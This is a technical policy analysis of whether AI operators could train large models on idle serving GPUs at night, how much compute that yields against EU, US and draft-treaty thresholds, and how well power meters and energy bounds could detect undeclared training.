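Language models make it harder to lend GPUs between serving and training because each job fills most of a GPU's memory, so the operator has to unload one model and load another before switching. Operators can avoid this by leaving the serving model in place and fitting some training around it. *DeltaServe* (2026) and *MOLT* (2026) both present systems that fine-tune models on GPUs that are also serving users. This sharing can use much shorter gaps in demand, but fine-tuning typically needs far less compute than training a model from scratch.

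FaPES, a 2024 system described by Diao, Qu and Wu, is closer to Aryl's approach. It divides a GPU cluster into virtual clusters for training and serving, and lends capacity between them. The boundary exists only in software, so no particular machines are reserved for either kind of work.

Sample generation in reinforcement learning suits lent servers especially well because it needs only a copy of the current model and a supply of prompts, and each answer is independent of the others. The Ant Group system of Shi and colleagues runs it on idle serving GPUs. If the operator takes a server back, the run loses a few unfinished answers and the other servers continue. The synchronous part, which updates the weights, can stay on permanent training machines.

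The main difficulty is keeping the copies of the model current. After each update, the operator has to send new weights to all the servers that generate answers, or accept answers from a slightly older model. A server that joins for only a few minutes may spend much of that time loading weights. Longer loans, like those at Tencent, reduce this problem.

### How common is backfilling?

In 2022, Li and colleagues wrote that companies commonly built separate clusters for training and serving. They repeated this in the 2023 version and added that few companies used elastic training. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) similarly says that training and serving large language models both require large, fixed allocations, because the GPUs exchange data constantly. It describes a few huge jobs with top priority occupying most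 of a cluster.

Several large operators nevertheless lend GPUs for training. The company that uses EasyScale had installed it in two production clusters by 2022, one of them with more than 10,000 GPUs. Tencent has used WeFlex for over a year, although WeFlex borrows GPUs from another kind of training rather than from serving. Both accounts come from engineers who measured their own systems in use. They have an interest in reporting good results, but they had little reason to make up the lending itself.

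DeepSeek says it moves servers to research and training at night. This is the only one of these accounts in which a leading developer of language models describes its own serving fleet, but it is weaker evidence than the others. DeepSeek reports how many servers were serving users, but not how many it moved, what they trained or how often it had to interrupt the work.

All of these operators except the unnamed company are Chinese or write about Chinese clusters. Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so they may have a stronger reason than American ones to use every GPU they own. American developers also have quiet hours, but could run batch requests or lease out their GPUs then instead. The lack of comparable accounts from them is weak evidence about whether they train in those hours, since companies rarely have to publish how they schedule their machines.

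Backfilling is probably uncommon outside the largest operators. Cast AI reports average GPU utilisation of 5%, which would be hard to explain if many ordinary companies ran training in their idle hours. But Cast AI is a vendor, and its figure may well overstate how idle GPUs are.

The large operators mostly describe a changing collection of separate jobs, many of them small enough to stop, move and restart within minutes. None of these operators reports a single large run that depended entirely on borrowed GPUs.

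## How large a training run could the spare hours support?

The size of the training run that spare hours could support depends on the type of job as well as the number of idle accelerators. A job suits borrowed capacity if it can run on whatever machines are free, exchanges little data between them and loses little work when interrupted. Small experiments come close to this. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from trillions of words of text, is almost the opposite. It has traditionally used most of a model's training compute, so it is the most important stage for rules on large runs.

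### Which jobs suit capacity that closes every morning?

| Job | Network between servers | Memory | Accelerators needed | Loss when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | Little or none | Often one server | A few | Seconds or minutes |
| Fine-tuning | Fast within a small group | Several times what serving needs | Tens or hundreds | Minutes |
| Sample generation for reinforcement learning | Enough to deliver new weights | About the same as serving | Any number | A few unfinished answers |
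| Synchronous pretraining | Fast between all servers | Several times what serving needs | Thousands, usually a fixed number | 10 to 30 minutes for every accelerator |

A researcher who tests a new setting on a small model may need only one server, and can stop and restart the job with little lost time. Even jobs on dozens of GPUs restart fairly quickly. *Leto* (2026) measures recovery from a hardware failure at 88 seconds for a language model on 64 A100s, the generation before the H100. Starting the software and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took the other 53. A planned stop mostly avoids the repeated work. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports a recovery time of 150 seconds, not counting repeated work, for a model with 2.3 billion weights on 64 nodes.

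Memory often limits fine-tuning more than the network does. A training system keeps several numbers for every weight, including averages of its recent changes, while a serving system needs only the weight itself. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 480 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Each checkpoint was about 1,295 gigabytes, or almost 13 bytes per weight, while serving software usually stores one or two. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding that checkpoint would take 17 of them, not counting working space. Developers need far less memory if they train only a small set of added weights.

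Shi and colleagues explain that a second large model on a serving GPU would take up memory the serving software uses to store users' conversations, so the software could handle only much shorter conversations. Their system therefore gives each GPU entirely to one model at a time.

### Reinforcement learning

*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) speeds up reinforcement learning by generating some of the samples on GPUs that their owner can take back at any time, while a permanent, tightly linked cluster updates the weights. The system collects each answer token by token, so another GPU can continue a half-written answer after an interruption. With models of 8 to 32 billion weights, training ran 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast as on the permanent cluster alone.

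In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated samples on GPUs that were also serving users. Serving clusters are sometimes in a different data centre from the training cluster, connected by a link of only 10 to 200 gigabits per second. Sending a full copy of a large model over that link could take minutes. Fewer than 5% of the weights changed in each update, so the system sent only the changes, which took less than 20 seconds even at 20 gigabits per second. The tests used at most 48 training GPUs and 64 serving GPUs.

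Composer 2, the model behind the programming tool Cursor, has about a trillion weights and is evidence that this works at a much larger scale. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers generated samples in clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each update, they uploaded a few gigabytes of changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each sampling cluster downloaded them. The sampling clusters were not necessarily spare serving capacity, but the network requirements would be the same if they were.

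Generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning (over 70% in Gao and colleagues' measurements), but not always most of the FLOP. A model uses roughly two FLOP per weight for each token it generates and six for each token it trains on. If the trainer uses every generated token once, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. It takes longer because generating tokens makes poor use of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Generation's share of the FLOP rises when the trainer discards samples that teach the model little. Some steps in one test produced 5.7 times as many samples as the developer had asked for, and at that ratio generation would account for about two-thirds of the FLOP. Counting generation toward a threshold could therefore almost triple a run's total.

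### The network that pretraining needs

The servers in a synchronous pretraining run combine their results at every step, so they all need fast links to one another. Each Solar Open server had eight network ports with a combined capacity of 3,200 gigabits per second. The fastest link Gao and colleagues describe between a serving site and a training site carries 200 gigabits per second, one-sixteenth as much, and all the servers would have to share it.

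*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the network that Meta built to connect several nearby buildings for its largest runs. Messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta keeps the GPUs that exchange data most often in the same building.

Serving needs much less communication between servers than training does. A large model may need fast links within a group of a dozen servers, but separate groups have little to send each other. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, under an agreement, inspectors could limit the links between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that users' text could pass through but the much larger exchanges in training could not.

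A fleet built only for serving may therefore lack the network for a large run. Operators publish little about how they connect their serving sites, so it is hard to tell how common this is. A company that plans to move servers between serving and training, as DeepSeek does, has a good reason to pay for the faster network. It can also choose which servers to empty. Customers who rent spare GPUs from a cloud company don't have that choice and often get GPUs scattered over many servers with slow links. *Spotlight* (2026) gives this as the reason such GPUs suit sample generation but not tightly coupled training.

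Some newer methods make pretraining less dependent on the network. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and combine their changes only periodically. If they combine them every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as they would by combining them at every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version in which the groups don't wait for each other. A central program combines the changes from whichever groups are ready, and a group that has been offline collects the latest weights when it returns.

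This could suit a serving fleet, because groups could join as their servers became free and leave as users returned. However, Google's team designed the method for hardware failures. They trained models on thousands of chips and simulated failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million, assuming that each chip failed about once a year. With 16 groups, the simulated cluster spent 86% of its time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink and grow. A serving fleet would be a much harder test, because nearly all of the borrowed chips would leave every morning.

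### The cost of restarting every night

Stopping training in the morning is quick. The Solar Open cluster saved a checkpoint in 18 to 32 seconds. Restarting takes longer, partly because the servers have to reconnect to one another. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites up to 1,000 seconds to set up the connections between 2,048 GPUs. Meta, which uses its own version of the connection software, needed 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000.

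| Source | Size of job | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| *Leto* | 64 GPUs | 35 seconds, plus repeated work |
| *PHOENIX* | 64 nodes | 150 seconds, plus repeated work |
| Lablup | 480 GPUs | 33 minutes on average to load |
| *FFTrainer* | 2,048 GPUs | Up to 1,000 seconds for connections alone |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 100,000 GPUs | Up to 10 minutes |

Meta restarted about 200 times as many GPUs as Lablup in less than a third of the time, so good engineering evidently matters more than the size of the job. An allowance of 20 minutes a night for the example fleet is between the two restart times and takes up about 4% of an eight-hour night. An allowance of 33 minutes would take up 7%.

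These averages leave out attempts that fail. Only 13 of the 104 Solar Open sessions that engineers started by hand reached training. The hardware was new, and some of those failures were probably part of getting it to work. In one early attempt, the data took more than eight hours to load, which would have used up a whole night on a serving fleet. A run that restarts every night risks these problems far more often than one that stops only when something breaks.

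Hardware failures would also reduce each night's training time. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a run on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a run on 40,000 GPUs, or 5,000 servers, would have about four interruptions in eight hours. Failures were more frequent at 100,000 GPUs, where Meta had one every 18 minutes. The same rate per GPU would cause about eleven interruptions a night on 40,000 GPUs. If each took ten minutes to fix, the run would lose between 40 minutes and almost two hours a night.

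The lower figure is more realistic for an experienced operator, because Meta lost only 3% to 5% of its training time at 32,000 GPUs. Meta has since developed a method that, after a failure, restarts only the affected group of GPUs while the others continue. At about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. Meta checked the effect on the model's quality by extrapolating from tests on 256 GPUs.

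### Compute in the example fleet

The spare compute is the number of free accelerators multiplied by their peak rate, the share of that rate that training achieves, and the time in seconds. The example fleet has 30,000 spare accelerators on average over the day:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP per day

The fleet could then reach 10^25 FLOP in 11 days and 10^26 in 110. To do so, it would need a perfectly elastic job that used every accelerator as soon as it became free. A conventional synchronous run needs a fixed number. Suppose it gets 40,000 accelerators for eight hours each night:

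40,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 28,800 ≈ 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP per night

Training on the fixed block would take 25 nights to reach 10^25 FLOP and 248 to reach 10^26. If restarting takes 20 minutes each night, the nightly total falls to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the runs take 26 and 259 nights. Hardware failures at Meta's lower rate would add about 4% more time. The fixed block leaves more than half of the spare accelerator-hours unused, which the operator could give to smaller jobs.

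A larger block would not necessarily yield more compute, because it would be free for less of the night. If spare capacity rose and fell in a smooth wave between zero and 52,000 accelerators, a block of 50,000 would be free for three hours, 40,000 for nearly eight and 30,000 for almost eleven. The 30,000 block would yield slightly more compute than the 40,000 block and more than twice as much as the 50,000 block. Frequent restarts also favour smaller blocks, because each restart idles every accelerator in the run.

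Over a full day, the 40,000 accelerators do as much training as about 12,800 that train continuously. An operator could get the same compute by adding 13% to its fleet and using the new machines only for training. That would be expensive, but it would avoid the nightly restarts and let the run use a network built for training. A single large run in the quiet hours makes most sense for an operator that can't buy more chips.

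The example fleet's average occupancy of 65% is close to what recent traffic data suggest. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) analyses 30 days of traffic on a public marketplace for AI models, where the busiest hour had 2.6 times the tokens of the quietest. A fleet sized for that peak with a 10% margin would average 63% occupancy. If the operator kept the margin in reserve, about 28% of the fleet would be free for training, compared with 30% in the example.

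DeepSeek's shallower trough would leave only 17,500 accelerators free on average in a fleet of this size. An elastic job would then need 19 days for 10^25 FLOP and 189 days for 10^26. A service with users spread around the world might never have 40,000 free at once. Training in 8-bit could take little more than half as long, because an H100 can execute 8-bit operations about twice as fast as the 16-bit operations assumed here.

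Smaller fleets have much less spare compute. With 10,000 accelerators, an elastic job would take 110 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a fixed block of 4,000 would take 259 nights. DeepSeek had about 410 spare GPUs on average during the day it described in 2025. At the same efficiency, they would supply about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, reaching 10^24 FLOP in 81 days and 10^25 FLOP in more than two years.

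### Legal and proposed thresholds

The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than this in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. Recital 111 counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total. Reinforcement learning before release would presumably count too, including the compute used to generate samples.

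The European Commission can change the figure as technology develops. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026.

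California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Neither law forbids a run because of its size.

Some proposed treaties would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Two would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The strictest, a 2025 draft by Scher and other researchers, would also limit post-training, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to 10^23 FLOP and require monitoring of training above 10^22.

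The table applies the earlier calculations to these thresholds. The fixed blocks lose 20 minutes a night to restarting.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Elastic job, example fleet | Fixed block, example fleet | Fixed block, fleet one-tenth the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Strictest draft treaty, post-training | 3 hours | 2 hours | 3 nights |
| 10^24 | Strictest draft treaty, all training | 1 day | 3 nights | 26 nights |
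| 10^25 | EU law and one draft treaty | 11 days | 26 nights | 259 nights |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 110 days | 259 nights | 7 years |
| 10^27 | Two draft treaties | 3 years | 7 years | 71 years |

The post-training limit would be the easiest to break in the quiet hours. The example fleet would pass 10^23 FLOP in its first night even if sample generation achieved only 20% of the chips' peak rate, so a verifier would have no second night of data to compare.

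Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. The 40,000 accelerators in the night block have a combined peak of 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, four times the lower limit. An operator could get around a monthly limit on compute by spreading a run over more nights, but that would not work for a limit on speed.

### How recent runs compare

The night block could repeat GPT-3's training in less than one night. Solar Open trained for about 1,300 hours on 480 B200s. If each B200 is as fast as slightly more than two H100s, the block could repeat that run in about five nights.

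Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, was much larger. Its training compute was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Meta's paper on the model, which would take the night block 98 nights. That is a long time for a training run but still feasible.

Developers publish less about their newest models. Salpekar and colleagues write that training after Llama 3 grew to between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs. Running 100,000 H100-class accelerators for three months, with productive training 80% of the time, would provide about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The night block would take more than a year and a half to match that. By then, competitors with dedicated clusters would probably have released several newer models.

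An operator with a fleet the size of the example could comfortably fit runs of up to about 10^24 FLOP into the quiet hours. A run of 10^25 is plausible within a month if the serving site has a network fast enough for pretraining. A run of 10^26 would take more than eight months in a fixed block, so it is unlikely unless elastic pretraining works nearly as well on borrowed servers as it does in simulations of hardware failure. A run of 10^27 is not feasible.

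Some companies own far more than 100,000 accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the example fleet would have only about 0.5%. A fleet ten times its size could in theory reach 10^26 FLOP in 26 nights. But the training run would need 400,000 accelerators to be free at once, and a serving fleet that large would normally be spread over several regions with different quiet hours and slow links between them. Its operator could more easily train a separate 10^25 FLOP model in each region.

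## Do the daily load curve and the energy total reveal the training?

Neither the daily load curve nor the energy total from a facility meter is strong evidence of training by itself. The curve shows whether the accelerators are busy at night, but batch requests can keep them as busy as training does. The energy total sets an upper limit on the undeclared work a site could have done, but that limit is loose unless the verifier can also check the operator's declared work.

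### A day's load in the example fleet

One might expect backfilling to flatten the load curve. Whether it does depends on how much power an accelerator draws in serving compared with training. Suppose an accelerator in the example fleet draws 0.7 kW when serving, compared with 1.0 kW when training and 0.3 kW when idle. At the peak, with 95,000 accelerators serving and 5,000 in reserve, the load is:

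95,000 × 0.7 + 5,000 × 0.3 = 68,000 kW, or 68 MW

At the trough, 43,000 are serving and 57,000 are idle, which brings the load down to 47 MW. If training jobs take the 52,000 free accelerators, the load becomes:

43,000 × 0.7 + 52,000 × 1.0 + 5,000 × 0.3 = 83,600 kW, or about 84 MW

With backfilling, the site draws more power before dawn than at its busiest hour. If serving draws 1.0 kW instead, the daily load curve is flat.

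| Serving power per accelerator | Peak | Trough, no training | Trough, filled with training | Daily average, no training | Daily average, all spare hours filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 kW | 68 MW | 47 MW | 84 MW | 56 MW | 77 MW |
| 1.0 kW | 96.5 MW | 60 MW | 96.5 MW | 75.5 MW | 96.5 MW |

The gap between the filled trough and the peak equals the difference between training and serving power per accelerator, multiplied by 52,000. It is 15.6 MW in the first row and zero in the second. The gap also depends on how many accelerators run training. With serving at 0.7 kW, the fixed night block of 40,000 accelerators would raise the trough to 75 MW, while training on about 30,000 would bring it level with the peak. A backfilling site can therefore have a night load below, equal to or above its daytime load.

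### How much power does serving draw?

Serving takes more power while the model reads a prompt than while it writes the answer. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts the draw at 80–90% of a GPU's rated power during reading and 40–60% during writing. Rated power is the most a chip is designed to draw continuously, 700 W for an H100. Writing takes most of the time, and *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) accordingly found that language models generally draw much less than the rated power. That supports the lower figure of 0.7 kW.

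A busy server reads some prompts while it writes answers to others, so its power rises with the number of requests it handles at once. *The 1/W Law* (2026) fits a curve to measurements of an H100 and gives it an idle draw of 300 W and a nominal draw of 600 W, or 86% of the rating. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs ten times a second in 405 serving runs and 1,788 fine-tuning runs. In both kinds of work, a heavier load raised power only until the GPU approached its limit. Beyond that point, extra work lengthened users' waits or the training run, but power hardly changed.

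The most useful whole-site comparison comes from a US national laboratory study, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026). The study measured servers with four H100s and two CPUs each, rated at a combined 3.52 kW. Serving a 70-billion-parameter model drew up to about 2.8 kW per server, or 0.7 kW per GPU, before cooling and other overhead. In simulations of whole facilities based on such measurements, a site running training and fine-tuning peaked at about 73% of its rated power, while a serving site reached 80%.

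Serving therefore drew about 10% more power than training in these simulations. If the same were true of the example fleet, a serving accelerator would draw 1.1 kW. The fleet's load would peak at 106 MW and still dip slightly at night, to 101 MW, even with every free accelerator training.

That result probably understates the power of a large training run, because the two training jobs, fine-tuning a language model and training a fairly small image generator, didn't keep the GPUs close to their limit. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an eight-GPU H100 server drew 8.4 kW while training, or 1.05 kW per GPU. They also cite a study of cloud data centres in which training peaked about 3% below the available power and serving about 21% below it. On those figures, serving would draw roughly 0.8 kW per GPU in the example fleet.

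Published measurements thus support any value from 0.7 to 1.1 kW. An operator that backfills is likely to be towards the upper end, because it has to free servers by moving the night's requests onto the others, which keeps those busy.

The idle figure is also uncertain. Servers at the national laboratory drew 420 W with no work, or about 100 W per GPU. The 300 W in *The 1/W Law* comes from a curve fitted to tests with at least one request running, so it probably describes a GPU with a model loaded and almost no work. If idle GPUs drew 100 W, the example fleet's unfilled trough would fall to 36 MW, and backfilling would add 47 MW instead of 36 MW.

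### What a full night load can show

Wilkins and colleagues simulated a serving site that gives a rough check on the example fleet's load curve without training. The site had 240 servers and received requests in the pattern of one day's traffic to a Microsoft coding service. Its load averaged 0.63 MW and peaked at 0.75 MW, so the average was 84% of the peak. Without training, the example fleet's average is 82% of its peak if serving draws 0.7 kW and 78% if it draws 1.0 kW. Filling all the spare hours with training raises these to 92% and 100%.

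A verifier might hope to use this ratio as a test, since a steadier load would suggest training. It would work poorly, because a well-used serving site is also steady. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at both kinds of site, with the average share of servers in use set at four levels:

| Average share of servers in use | Peak ÷ average load, training and fine-tuning site | Peak ÷ average load, serving site |
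|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

At 40% and above, the two columns are almost the same. The training site also had a daily cycle, because researchers submit more jobs during working hours. Its load tended to rise after 8 a.m. and peak after 4 p.m., while the serving site's rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. At 80%, a queue of waiting jobs kept the training site full for most of the year. These results come from simulations based on job and request records from several unrelated places, so the exact hours matter less than the similarity between the two sites.

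A night load above the daytime peak can also show the verifier that some accelerators are doing more power-hungry work than ordinary serving. If serving draws 0.7 kW per accelerator, the example fleet would draw only 70 MW with all 100,000 accelerators answering users, so a reading of 84 MW could not come from ordinary serving alone.

That work need not be training. *WattGPU* (2026) tested 42 language models on batch requests and found that most GPUs ran close to their rated power whichever model they used. Using rated power to predict the actual draw gave a median error of 4.4%. If 52,000 accelerators spent the trough on batch requests at 1.0 kW each, the meter would read the same 84 MW as with training. A daily curve cannot distinguish the two, though more frequent readings might, by showing the rhythm of the power draw.

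A change in the curve is easier to interpret than its shape. An operator that starts filling its quiet hours with training raises the example fleet's night load by 36 MW, or 77%, which any meter would record. If the operator has declared its fleet as serving only, the verifier has good reason to ask what changed. The cause might be a new batch service or a large customer in another time zone. A small run would not stand out, because training on 1,000 accelerators adds only 0.7 MW. Moving 1,750 idle accelerators to serving adds the same amount, and demand could easily vary by that much from one night to the next.

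A low night load is better evidence, because it rules out training on all the accelerators that serving leaves free at night, but it doesn't rule out a smaller training run. The meter would read 47 MW whether 43,000 accelerators were serving and the rest were idle, or 24,600 were training and none were serving. To rule out the second case, the verifier would need evidence that the site was still serving users.

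### From an energy total to a limit on hidden work

The day's energy total is even less specific than the curve. The example fleet uses 1,848 MWh a day with serving at 0.7 kW and all the spare hours filled with training. With serving at 1.0 kW and no training, it uses 1,812 MWh. The totals differ by only 2%, even though the first case includes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training a day.

Wasil and colleagues propose converting energy into FLOP, and compare this to how economists use energy data to check a country's reported growth. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how well such a conversion could work against an operator that wants to cheat. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran. The verifier then has to determine how much additional work could have run within the energy total.

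The total energy E has three parts:

E = r_d C_d + r_u C_u + E_0

C_d is the number of declared operations and C_u the number of undeclared ones. The average energy per operation is r_d for declared work and r_u for undeclared work. E_0 is the overhead energy, which goes to everything besides computing, such as idling and cooling. The verifier knows E and C_d, but the other quantities only within a range.

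An honest operator might have used the most energy per operation that the hardware allows and had the highest possible overhead. To avoid accusing such an operator falsely, the verifier has to accept any total up to:

r_max C_d + E_0,max

The actual declared work may have cost as little as r_min per operation, with the lowest possible overhead. The difference between the two is energy that the verifier cannot account for, and undeclared work could have used it. Dividing this energy by r_u,min, the least that an undeclared operation can cost, gives the largest possible amount of hidden work:

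C_u ≤ [(r_max − r_min) C_d + ΔE_0] / r_u,min

Here ΔE_0 is the width of the range for overhead. The limit grows with C_d because the verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the honest work uses, and more work makes that uncertainty larger.

To compare machines of different sizes, Kimpson and colleagues divide everything by C_max, the number of operations the machine could execute at its peak rate in the declared number format over the same period. The hardware utilisation of the declared work is h = C_d / C_max. The energy limit becomes a straight line, s h + b, where:

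- s = (r_max − r_min) / r_u,min is the uncertainty about the cost of declared work, divided by the cheapest cost of undeclared work.
- b = ΔE_0 / (r_u,min C_max) is the part that comes from uncertainty about overhead.

Undeclared work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h is free. The symbol γ (gamma) is the peak rate in the format of the undeclared work divided by the peak rate in the declared format. It is 1 if both use 16-bit numbers. On an A100 it is 2 if the undeclared work uses 8-bit integers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Hidden work has to fit within both limits, so the smaller one applies:

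β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ]

A β (beta) of 0.5 means that the verifier cannot rule out hidden work equal to half of what the machine could have done in the declared format. As h increases, the bound first rises because declared work adds unexplained energy, then falls because declared work leaves less free time. The bound is zero at h = 1, when declared work fills the machine. If the hidden work is 8-bit, β can exceed 1.

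### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use on an Nvidia A100 by running the same large matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. Energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a difference of about 25 times. Number format accounted for most of this, changing energy use by a factor of 13.5. Data values changed it by a factor of 1.9, and memory location by only 4%.

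The main calculation rested on the assumption that the verifier could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. This narrowed the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The card's overhead varied between about 60 and 101 W, including an allowance for errors in its power sensor.

The experiment measured the energy used by undeclared work by adding different amounts of extra work to a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second period. Each extra 16-bit operation used about 0.77 picojoules, and each extra 8-bit operation about 0.53. These figures are lower than those for declared work because the card draws its idle power with or without the extra operations. To be cautious, the bound uses slightly lower figures of 0.76 and 0.51 picojoules.

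An A100 has a peak rate of 3.12 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. If the undeclared work is also 16-bit, the constants are:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.76 ≈ 1.43

b = 41.2 W / (0.76 × 10^−12 J × 3.12 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 0.17

The bound at three levels of utilisation is then:

| Hardware utilisation of declared work, h | Energy limit, s h + b | Machine-time limit, 1 − h | Bound, β |
|---|---|---|---|
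| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The highest value is 0.66, at a utilisation of 0.34. If the undeclared work can use 8-bit integers, it rises to 1.16, at a utilisation of 0.42. A power meter would then be of little use by itself, because it could not rule out more than a full machine's worth of hidden work.

The worst case is deliberately pessimistic because it combines the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the undeclared work that uses the least energy. There may be no real schedule that achieves all three at once. The worst case also uses Nvidia's published peak rates. With measured rates, the 8-bit figure falls from 1.16 to 0.91.

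To see how much of this room a real operator could use, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs with runs that contained undeclared work but passed the energy test. The largest amount they hid was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at a utilisation of about 0.22. Each extra operation used almost as little energy as the lowest-energy operations in their test of energy per operation, which multiplied zeros and computed nothing useful. The result shows that the ambiguity is real, but not that an operator could hide useful training on that scale.

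### Night and day in a serving fleet

If every serving accelerator in the example fleet had a hardware utilisation of about 20%, as in the LMSYS test, h for the whole fleet would be about 0.09 at the trough and 0.19 at the peak. Training usually achieves about 35%, so even a fleet full of training jobs would not reach 0.6. Therefore, only the energy limit matters for this fleet, at every hour.

If the undeclared work runs in 16-bit, the bound at the trough is about 0.30. Training on all 52,000 free accelerators would use 0.52 × 0.35, or 0.18 of the fleet's peak capacity, which is below that bound. If the A100 measurements apply to the fleet, an energy total alone could not rule out undeclared training on every free accelerator.

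The bound rises to about 0.45 at the peak, but an operator has far fewer machines available for hidden training then. The machine-time limit counts a serving GPU's unused arithmetic capacity as free time, but another large job couldn't use it. Only the 5,000 accelerators in reserve are free at the peak, and if used for training they would supply less than 0.02 of the fleet's capacity. Most of the risk is at night, when many machines are free and the energy test is too loose to show whether they are training.

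Openly declared training loosens the energy test. If the operator declares training on all 52,000 free accelerators, utilisation at the trough rises to about 0.27 and the bound rises to 0.56. The verifier then has to allow for uncertainty about the energy used by both the declared training and the serving.

Applying one A100's figures to a fleet is optimistic. The matrix multiplications in the A100 test kept the chip's arithmetic units busy, while serving spends much of its time moving data, and the energy that uses is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues found that the energy per output token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits reduced it by another 30%, and in 4 bits by 39%. A verifier that knew only how many tokens an operator had served would face a much wider range of possible energy use than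 the factor of two in the A100 test.

Newer chips weaken the 16-bit assumption. Kimpson and colleagues consider it reasonable because pretraining in 8-bit integers isn't practical. But an H100 also supports 8-bit floating point, which developers use for training, so γ could be 2 even for useful work.

The calculation also assumes a perfect meter on a single chip. In the experiment, the energy figures came from the GPU's own sensor, which an operator under inspection would control. A separate meter would have its own errors. A facility meter would also include cooling and power-conversion losses, which widen the range for overhead. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole facility, where an operator can choose how to spread its declared work across thousands of chips.

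### Checks that tighten the bound

A verifier with more than a meter can do much better. Kimpson and colleagues add checks and assumptions one at a time, starting from the case where undeclared work may use 8-bit integers:

| What the verifier can check or assume | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier also reruns the declared work, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
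| Undeclared operations also cost at least as much as those in a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is also that of a machine in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware, it can measure the energy used instead of allowing for a wide range of possible values. Some uncertainty remains because two chips never use exactly the same energy. Three other A100s of the same model came within 2–3% of the first, and the bound of 0.34 allows for a somewhat larger difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. If the verifier had to use a different type of chip, the difference might be 0.2 picojoules and the bound about 0.54. For serving, a rerun would also have to match the number of requests each GPU handled at once, because this strongly affects energy use.

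The verifier also needs to know the clock speed of the operator's chips. Chips run at a higher voltage when their clock is faster, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work only lowers the bound to about 1. Chips could report their clock speed securely, the site could agree to lock it, or an antenna could detect it from the chips' radio emissions, but none of these methods is ready for use.

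The next row depends on what the operator is trying to hide. Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model processing ordinary text, mostly in 8-bit numbers. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much as multiplying zeros. They tested only two arrangements of one layer, so other useful work could use less energy. If the figure holds, then even without a rerun it would reduce the example fleet's bound at the trough from 0.30 to about 0.09, half of what training on all the free accelerators would use.

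The last row excludes the power draw of a cold card, because a chip that computed throughout the period can't have been cold. This narrows the range for overhead from 41.2 W to 31.3 W.

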